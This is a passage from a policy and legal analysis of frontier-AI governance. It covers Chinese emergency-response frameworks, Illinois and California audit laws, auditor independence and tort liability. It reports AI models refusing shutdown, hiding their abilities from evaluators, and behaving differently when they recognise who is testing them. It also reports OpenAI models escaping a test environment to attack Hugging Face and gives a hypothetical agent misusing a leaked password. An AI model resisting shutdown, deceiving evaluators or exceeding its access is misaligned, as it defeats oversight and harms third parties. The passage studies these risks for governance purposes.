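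The paper presents this as an extension of China's system for handling emergencies. The Emergency Response Law divides that system into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, containing harm and rescuing people, and rebuilding. In February 2025, a national plan listed AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that require monitoring and prevention. Safety policies would serve the first phase, and repeated capability tests would serve the second. Zhang and colleagues compare these tests to seismic monitoring, although a model, unlike an earthquake, may be able to disguise the behaviour being measured.

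This approach would need no new regulator, and companies already know the registration process. Zhang and colleagues concede that it works best for dangers people can foresee and measure, that companies auditing themselves may hide problems, and that officials may impose rigid requirements. They suggest writing the duty into a future AI law, which would give it a firmer basis than a technical standard does.

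The registration rules leave a more serious gap. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal use, so a company could train a dangerous model and run it internally before the new conditions applied. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during this kind of internal use.

Timing matters even more for Chinese developers because many publish their models' weights, which cannot be recalled once others have downloaded them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Shanghai approach to this problem. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI. It recommends acting at lower levels of capability than for closed models, because a developer cannot monitor use or restore safeguards after release. It omits loss of control from its list of risks, citing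 no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. This is reasonable for a companion document, but developers would still need the general framework to assess loss of control.

### Law and policy in 2026

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. This gives AI safety a place in national legislation and could support later regulations, but it gives developers no specific duty to test for catastrophic risk. The article mainly supplies authority, one of the nine elements of an enforceable rule.

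The government moved faster when it was worried about a particular product. Early in 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate a user's software. The national emergency response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. By March, regulators had restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. They didn't need an AI statute because the state controls those organisations, so this is weak evidence of how they would restrain a private developer.

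In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. They told developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final decision. The Standard also reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said would be the world's first.

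TC260 published the next edition of the official framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), in September. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and might develop faster than people can control it. It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of a test to attack real systems. It calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports that under the framework's appendix on agents, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its high-risk actions.

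Framework 3.0 remains a set of recommendations, as does the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an expert report with contributors from Huawei, Tencent and several foreign institutions. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down.

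### Is China building binding controls?

One reading is that China is moving towards binding controls on severe risks. Its leaders have asked for early warning and emergency response, and each edition of the official framework has described loss of control in more detail. Chinese regulators often begin with guidance and make it binding later. They were willing to set numerical tests in GB/T 45654-2025, and the chatbot delays of 2023 show that they can hold back a profitable industry. On this reading, frameworks are an early stage of legislation, and the agent standard would be the next step.

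On the other reading, the frameworks are mainly guidance, while the binding rules concern content and services. For example, a mandatory standard already in force requires companies to label AI-generated content. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that after its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to issue more binding law but kept its influence through TC260's annual updates. The government has also pressed every industry to adopt AI, which gives officials a reason to avoid rules that would slow developers.

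Senior officials do not all give loss of control the same priority. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". That month the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published a list of six AI risks. The list began with threats to political security and included cyberattacks, leaks of secrets and foreign technological dominance, but not loss of control, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. A security minister would naturally focus on hostile states, so the omission does not show that the government dismisses the danger.

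The second reading describes the law in December 2026 more accurately, because no binding Chinese rule clearly requires a developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic capabilities or to withhold it if it fails. The evidence for the first reading mostly shows where regulation is heading, and it is strongest for agents. Much will depend on what the mandatory agent standard covers. If it covers only identities, permissions and data security, it could prevent many ordinary accidents while still allowing a developer to release a model that resists being shut down.

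## Independent audits and licensed verifiers

In 2026 Illinois and California turned to private auditors. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire one every year, and California will regulate the people who sell AI audits. Researchers had been proposing such checks since at least 2019, mainly because governments employ few people who understand frontier models. In China, by contrast, companies that register AI services test their own products and send the results to a regulator.

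### What an auditor examines

A capability evaluation measures what one model can do, while an audit examines the company that developed it, including its security, its internal use of models and its compliance with its own safety framework. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for help with biological weapons before its staff use the model widely. An outside evaluator tests the model, and it scores low. An auditor with access to the company's logs might discover that engineers had already been using the model for three weeks before the test, or that the evaluator had tested an earlier version. The company would then fail the audit even if the model were harmless. A company with a dangerous model could also pass, if its framework were weak and the auditor checked only whether the company had followed it.

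*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what such an audit should involve. Under its definition, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have secure access to non-public information. The audit should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and harms that emerge from social use, such as addiction to AI.

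Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company by one part of it, because risk arises from software, hardware and management together. A model can also do damage before anyone outside the company uses it, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test six months after the paper came out.

The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole organisation. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level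 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a company determined to deceive its auditor might still pass the best audit now available.

The access they want goes well beyond documents. Depending on the level, auditors might interview staff and study a model's internal workings, its training, the company's allocation of computing power and the records of its decisions. A developer could protect its secrets by showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, or by having an AI system summarise material the developer could not safely share.

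To stay independent, auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People who moved between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting their new jobs. The auditor would choose the measures, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depended on and lapse if they changed.

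The paper's 48 authors include Bengio, Bommasani, Casper and Anderljung, though authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Some work for organisations that could win audit contracts, such as the product-testing company UL Solutions. This gives them a stake in the proposal as well as practical knowledge of the work.

### Private regulators under licence

An auditor usually checks a company against standards that somebody else has written. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would let private bodies write the detailed rules too. Under the scheme in their *Regulatory Markets* (2023):

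1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators whose methods seem likely to achieve those outcomes.
3. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients and checks that they comply.
5. The government monitors the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

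Competition would give private regulators a reason to invent better and cheaper tests, which a government agency might never do. It would also let developers choose the most lenient regulator. The scheme depends on the government noticing when a regulator is too lenient, and with catastrophic risk it might not. For example, if a strict regulator keeps each client's chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year, a lax one allows 1 per cent, and each has five clients, the lax regulator still has an 86 per cent chance of going three years without a catastrophe, against 98.5 per cent for the strict one. The government would therefore have to judge regulators by their methods and by near misses, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to find in the private sector.

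Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If that protection is small, few developers will volunteer, but if it is large, developers have more reason to seek out a lenient certifier, and people injured by a certified model may go without compensation. Ball later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes a separate body to oversee the auditors.

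### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

Compulsory annual audits had been proposed before *Frontier AI Auditing* was published. California's vetoed SB 1047 had an audit clause, and so did the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which Representative Daniel Didech introduced in February 2025. Didech later became the chief House sponsor of SB 315. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The paper is therefore more useful for assessing the statute than for explaining its origins.

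The duty under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) begins on 1 January 2028. It applies to large frontier developers, which the Act defines by the same compute and revenue tests as California's SB 53. A company that later crosses the revenue threshold gets 90 days before the duty starts.

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which closely follows SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal use and misleading statements. The duty to report safety incidents is in another section, which the required audit doesn't cover. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor can check whether the company followed that part.

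The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which is the closest the auditor comes to judging quality. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework's thresholds are strict enough or whether a model is safe to release.

The Act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may forbid them to copy material or take notes, and may require them to read it on company premises. The Act does not mention interviews with staff, which Brundage and colleagues' proposal includes. It also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier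 AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of frontier AI. The first auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves.

A developer that receives its audit report on 1 June must publish a summary and a redacted copy by 1 July. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. When those officials ask to see the report, the developer may still remove trade secrets and security information, so the people who enforce the law may know less than the auditor. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected them to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

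A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A bad report carries no penalty itself, but it can show that a company broke its own framework, which does carry one. The state may accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law requires independent audits that are at least as strict.

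### California regulates the auditors

California's SB 813 was originally much closer to Ball's proposal. Under the 2025 version, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies for three-year terms to certify models and revoke the certification of those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

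The sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification and employs one of Brundage's co-authors. By June 2026 the bill no longer offered developers that presumption. It would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum and an advanced standard for AI systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) described the verifiers who would apply the advanced standard as "effectively super-auditors" and recorded opposition from several technology trade associations. Lawmakers then also removed the commission, and Governor Newsom signed the remaining bill on 9 September.

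The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency, which must publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations" by January 2028. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of their clients' control. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A recognised verifier may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on its findings. Companies don't have to hire a verifier, but one that does can mention the audit if it is sued, though the audit will not decide the case.

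AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, is compulsory for auditors. From January 2029, they must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The law covers far more than frontier models. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not assess their own earlier work or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their judgement. They cannot assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. They must list any gaps in the evidence they received and keep their records for ten years. State-licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

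Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. Mondaq reports that the agency must now publish the criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and open the register of auditors that year. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029. In the order, he also asked experts to consider further measures, including verifiers who would work inside frontier companies.

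The table compares the three laws.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is audited | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Any company that volunteers | Any company that commissions an audit of compliance with state law |
| Against what | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | The verifier's methods, which the state considers before recognising it | State law, using recognised industry standards where they exist |
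| Who pays | The developer | The client, at market rates | Usually the client |
| Who sees the result | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | The client, with no duty to publish | The client, with no duty to publish |
| What follows a failure | The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the failure breaks the Act | No automatic penalty for the client; the state can withdraw recognition from a poor verifier | The auditor suggests remedies; the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules |

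Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. California has a registration system for auditors, but audits there are not mandatory. A state could both require audits and license auditors, and Virginia may try to do so. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia's legislature has told a commission to recommend a licensing law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois and California bills.

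### Evaluators inside the companies

In June 2026, Anthropic asked for binding rules and published a draft framework for legislation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests. Under the framework, as summarised by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. The review would cover whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, a check that SB 315 does not expressly require.

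In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to verify that it had. The proposal needed no legislation. At Anthropic, the evaluators would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

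On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, this voluntary agreement commits the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

Neither the pledges nor the accord is enforceable as law. Both state a duty and name the companies that have accepted it, but no legislature adopted them, no regulator can act on a breach, and there is no penalty for one. An evaluator with a signed contract could perhaps sue a company that locked it out, but the public could not. A company that lied about its evaluators might face a deception case, but that risk would not stop a company from openly ending the arrangement, much as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

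The pledges still have some value. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, and evaluators who start earlier can find out what access they need. If Anthropic does what Amodei described, its evaluators may also see more than SB 315 guarantees.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on its client for income has a reason to be lenient. All three state laws let the developer choose and pay its own auditor. SB 315 bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The problem is worse in AI than in accountancy because there are few large developers. An auditor with four clients that pay equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

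Auditors depend on their reputations, as the usual reply points out, but that doesn't guarantee they will be honest. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. The prospect of collapse had not kept Andersen honest, and the collapse came after investors had lost their money. A penalty that comes after the harm is even less useful when the harm is catastrophic.

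Working inside a company creates a different kind of dependence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, go to staff drinks and end up reluctant to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people most, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Auditors who stay away from the staff will miss things, so the better remedy is probably to rotate auditors often and prevent the company from controlling their pay and careers.

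California's legislature weakened one protection for auditor independence. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress set up to oversee accounting firms after Enron. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. California's agency will have a modest version of the power to revoke accreditation when it can remove auditors from its register. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

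A more direct remedy is for the state to assign the auditors. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an agency would choose an auditor for each of them from an approved list. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar arrangement for industrial pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their pollution readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

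This is good evidence that the incentives matter, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much assigning auditors achieved alone. The experiment would be harder to repeat with AI, because a second inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but two competent auditors might disagree in good faith about whether a developer's controls are adequate. Assigning auditors would also require an agency that can recognise competent ones and won't use its choice to punish a company the government dislikes.

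### Too few people and unsettled methods

In 2025 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned California legislators that the auditing industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. Illinois's later start date partly addresses these concerns. It leaves roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

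That may not be long enough. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit work they don't understand. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the people who know how to train a frontier model have recently worked for a company that does. SB 315 allows an auditing firm to contract with technical experts instead of employing them, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations form consortia. Both measures would spread the existing experts across more audits without increasing their number.

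An audit can also go out of date. SB 315 requires only one a year, and a developer may release several models between audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend reviewing slow-moving matters such as management periodically, starting a new review after a major release or a serious incident, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically.

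Better schedules will not help if the tests mislead. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported that frontier models behaved differently when its researchers kept the tasks the same but changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this was not visible in newer models and that the field did not know how to solve the problem.

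Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Steinhardt doubts that such random samples would reveal new problems before they happened. If a model acts more cautiously when tested, this affects an audit of the company less than a capability test, because the model's caution does not alter the record of who approved its release. But if a safety framework bases safeguards on a test score, and the score is wrong, an auditor could correctly report that the company had followed its framework while the model remained dangerous.

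### What happens after a bad report

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer released a model without a safeguard that its own framework required. Under Illinois's SB 315, the developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days, and the Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million. The model can stay on the market in the meantime, and the developer does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

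Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, regards this as the central weakness of outside testing. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Publicity can put some pressure on companies, since customers and insurers may avoid a company with a bad report, but it works poorly when the company can redact the worst findings for security reasons.

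A legislature could require the company to correct a serious failing by a deadline, require the auditor to report the failing directly to the regulator, or let the regulator suspend the model until someone had checked the correction. Amodei's June proposal to block unsafe releases would go further than any of the three state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would place evaluators inside frontier companies. An auditor's mistakes would do more harm under stronger powers, so a quick appeals process and better tests than auditors have now would be needed.

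According to Broadband Breakfast, CDT warned in a September paper that audit rules can create "regulatory moats", which protect large companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply. SB 315 largely avoids this by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less. CDT also observed that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights and liberties. That criticism applies to SB 315, whose required frameworks cover only catastrophic risk. It applies less to AB 1405, whose rules could also cover audits of whether hiring software complies with California's discrimination law.

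## Liability: research as evidence of reasonable care

Expert guidance on AI can affect a company in court without any new statute. If someone injured by an AI system sues its developer, the court may have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and published research is evidence on that question. SB 1047 would have written a duty of reasonable care into California's AI law, but American courts have long applied the same test to railways and shipowners.

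### How research enters a negligence claim

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, that this failure caused their loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

A company whose activity creates a risk of physical harm generally owes a duty to anyone it could foreseeably hurt. Duty is harder to establish when the claimant argues that the company should have stopped someone else from causing harm. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the claimants in the 41 resulting lawsuits argue that OpenAI should have alerted the police, and OpenAI replies that it had no duty to. The claimants say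 that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities, which, if true, would make the company's safety review evidence against it.

Many American courts decide whether a defendant was careless by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. Under the formula Judge Learned Hand gave in a 1947 case about a drifting barge, a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Research can help a court estimate all three. An expert witness may rely on published studies, though the judge first checks whether the expert's methods are reliable. Testimony based on a repeated experiment on how often agents misuse passwords should pass that check more easily than testimony based on a forecast of human extinction.

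Industry custom is also evidence, so an AI developer that skips a test most of its rivals run looks careless. But following custom does not prove reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The court held the owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might be careless for skipping a test that nobody runs if researchers had shown that it was cheap and useful.

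A developer's safety framework can show that the company recognised a danger and thought a precaution practical. Courts usually don't treat an internal policy as the legal standard, since a cautious company would then face more liability than one that had promised nothing. A claimant could also argue that a developer that ignored its framework broke SB 53 and was therefore negligent. American courts accept this argument only if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the harm in question.

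Warnings and test records can also help a claimant. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors its models might gain access to other organisations' systems. After that warning, Anthropic would find it hard to argue in court that such access was unforeseeable. Staying silent was also risky, because securities law penalises companies that hide material risks from investors. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, several states listed the company records that concerned them in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), including records of past evaluations in which OpenAI had prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking.

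### A skipped test

Suppose a government institute and four leading developers recommend the same test for new agents. Testers leave a password where the agent can find it and see whether the agent uses it without permission. One developer skips the test and saves $300,000. A month after release, a customer asks the agent to find cheap storage for a shipment. The agent finds a leaked password, enters a cold-storage company's network and changes a temperature setting, and $10 million worth of vaccines spoil.

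The cold-storage company sues. Its experts estimate that the agent had a 10 per cent chance of causing such a loss, which makes the expected loss $1 million. Published studies suggest that the test detects this behaviour 40 per cent of the time, so it would have reduced the expected loss by $400,000. Because the test would have cost only $300,000, the developer was careless under Hand's formula.

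The claim may still fail on causation. The company must show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the loss, and a 40 per cent detection rate suggests that it probably would not have. The company would need more specific evidence, such as logs of the agent misusing passwords during training. Some states let patients recover for a lost chance of survival when a doctor is careless, but courts have rarely extended that rule beyond medicine. The same research can therefore prove that a developer should have run a test and help the developer avoid liability for skipping it.

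Compensation also depends on the kind of damage. Spoiled vaccines are damaged property, but if the agent had only disabled the company's website and cost it a week of sales, courts in many states would have denied compensation because the loss was purely financial. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to local businesses that lost customers after a large gas leak near Los Angeles. The rule would be a serious obstacle to claims after an AI-driven market crash, in which nearly all the losses would be financial.

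### Weil's argument for larger damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that ordinary damages give developers too little reason to avoid catastrophe. His 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes larger awards in near-miss cases, in which a system did limited harm but could easily have done far more. The argument has four premises:

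1. An AI system could do more damage than its developer or any insurer could pay for.
2. Ordinary damages do not deter that part of the risk, because a developer's losses stop at bankruptcy.
3. Some smaller accidents result from the same risky conduct, and the precautions that would have prevented them would also make a catastrophe less likely.
4. A court can estimate the uninsurable risk that the developer took and add a corresponding sum to the damages for the smaller accident.

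Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $5 million, because it cannot pay more than it is worth. If the system also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident, a court could add $950 million to the damages for that accident. The expected cost of that addition is $95 million, which makes up the difference.

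National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* supports the first premise by quoting Anthropic's own warning that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The second premise follows from limited liability, though managers may have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival.

The third premise is less certain. A model that escapes a test and steals passwords reveals a weakness in containment that could matter much more with a later model. But a model that helps a terrorist make a virus might not cause a smaller accident beforehand, in which case no court would have had a chance to award the extra damages.

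Judges and juries would find the fourth premise hard to satisfy. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the added sum would fall from $950 million to $95 million, and researchers disagree about that chance by much more than a factor of ten. Regulators would face the same uncertainty when deciding how strict a rule should be, but they could revise the rule later. Weil's proposal would also require a change in the law, because American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $10 million in damage, the added sum in the example would be 95 times the compensation.

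### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil would also apply strict liability to frontier AI, so that a developer would pay for certain harms however careful it had been. American courts already do this for activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the cold-storage company would have to prove that the agent caused its loss, but not that the skipped test would have prevented it. Research would instead serve as evidence that no known precaution makes such agents safe. However, courts have kept this category of activities narrow, and a developer could answer that AI is not uncommon, since millions of people use it every day.

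Plaintiffs can also bring product liability claims, which depend on whether the court regards an AI system as a product. According to Infobae, OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge litigation that ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed.

Larger damages and strict liability are of little use against a company that cannot pay. Weil therefore suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Insurers could charge less to developers that run the tests researchers recommend, which would give developers a financial reason to follow the guidance even if it isn't law. But insurers have few past losses to base premiums on, and Anthropic's filing suggests that full cover for a catastrophe may not exist. US nuclear law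 deals with a similar problem by requiring each plant operator to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. It also caps the industry's total liability, which makes the risk insurable but leaves the public to bear losses above the cap.

Another objection is that a lawsuit comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. The usual reply is that companies take care in advance because they expect to pay for any harm they cause. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Josh Hawley predicted this at a Senate hearing in September 2026. But a 2020 review by Michelle Mello and colleagues found that a higher risk of malpractice suits was mostly not associated with better medical care. The comparison is imperfect, since insurance shields most doctors from the cost of their own mistakes. A developer that expects to make a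 fortune from one more release may also give little weight to a lawsuit years away.

Liability could also slow useful work. A developer that released a medical system would pay for the system's errors but receive only part of the benefit to patients who recovered sooner, so full liability could keep a system off the market even if it did more good than harm. A negligence rule reduces this problem because a careful developer pays nothing, but anyone its system injures gets no compensation.

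### California's case against OpenAI

California is suing over the Hugging Face attack under unfair competition and public nuisance law, using much of the evidence that a negligence claim would. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. The state does not have to prove that it suffered a loss itself, and Hugging Face is not a claimant.

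The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI could foresee an AI-powered cyberattack because it had warned of them for nearly a decade. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, for weeks missed signs that agents had left the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The allegation that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments is weaker on its own, because evaluators recommend testing models without safeguards to find out what they can do. It is stronger when combined with the allegation that the test environment could not contain the models.

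The nuisance claim calls for a balancing test much like Hand's formula. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar theory against an opioid manufacturer.

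The state wants OpenAI to change its testing, surrender profits, and return any money or property it gained unlawfully. A judge who ordered changes to the testing would have to define safe testing and would probably use expert guidance to do so.

Four non-profits filed a broader suit that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the industry's own statements, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms. Such statements show that the companies knew of a danger, but not which precautions a careful company would have taken. California law also requires private claimants, but not the Attorney General, to show that they lost money or property because of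 unfair competition.

Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October over a different matter. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that these states allege OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

### Bills on agents, lawsuits and audits

Federal anti-hacking law generally requires that a person acted intentionally, so it is hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal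 liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block violations.

Research would matter to both parts of the test for developer liability. An evaluation that revealed a model's hacking ability would show that the developer knew about it, and published guidance would help a court decide which safeguards were reasonable. A developer would also gain less by not testing, because "reason to know" could make it liable for ignoring what others had found in similar models.

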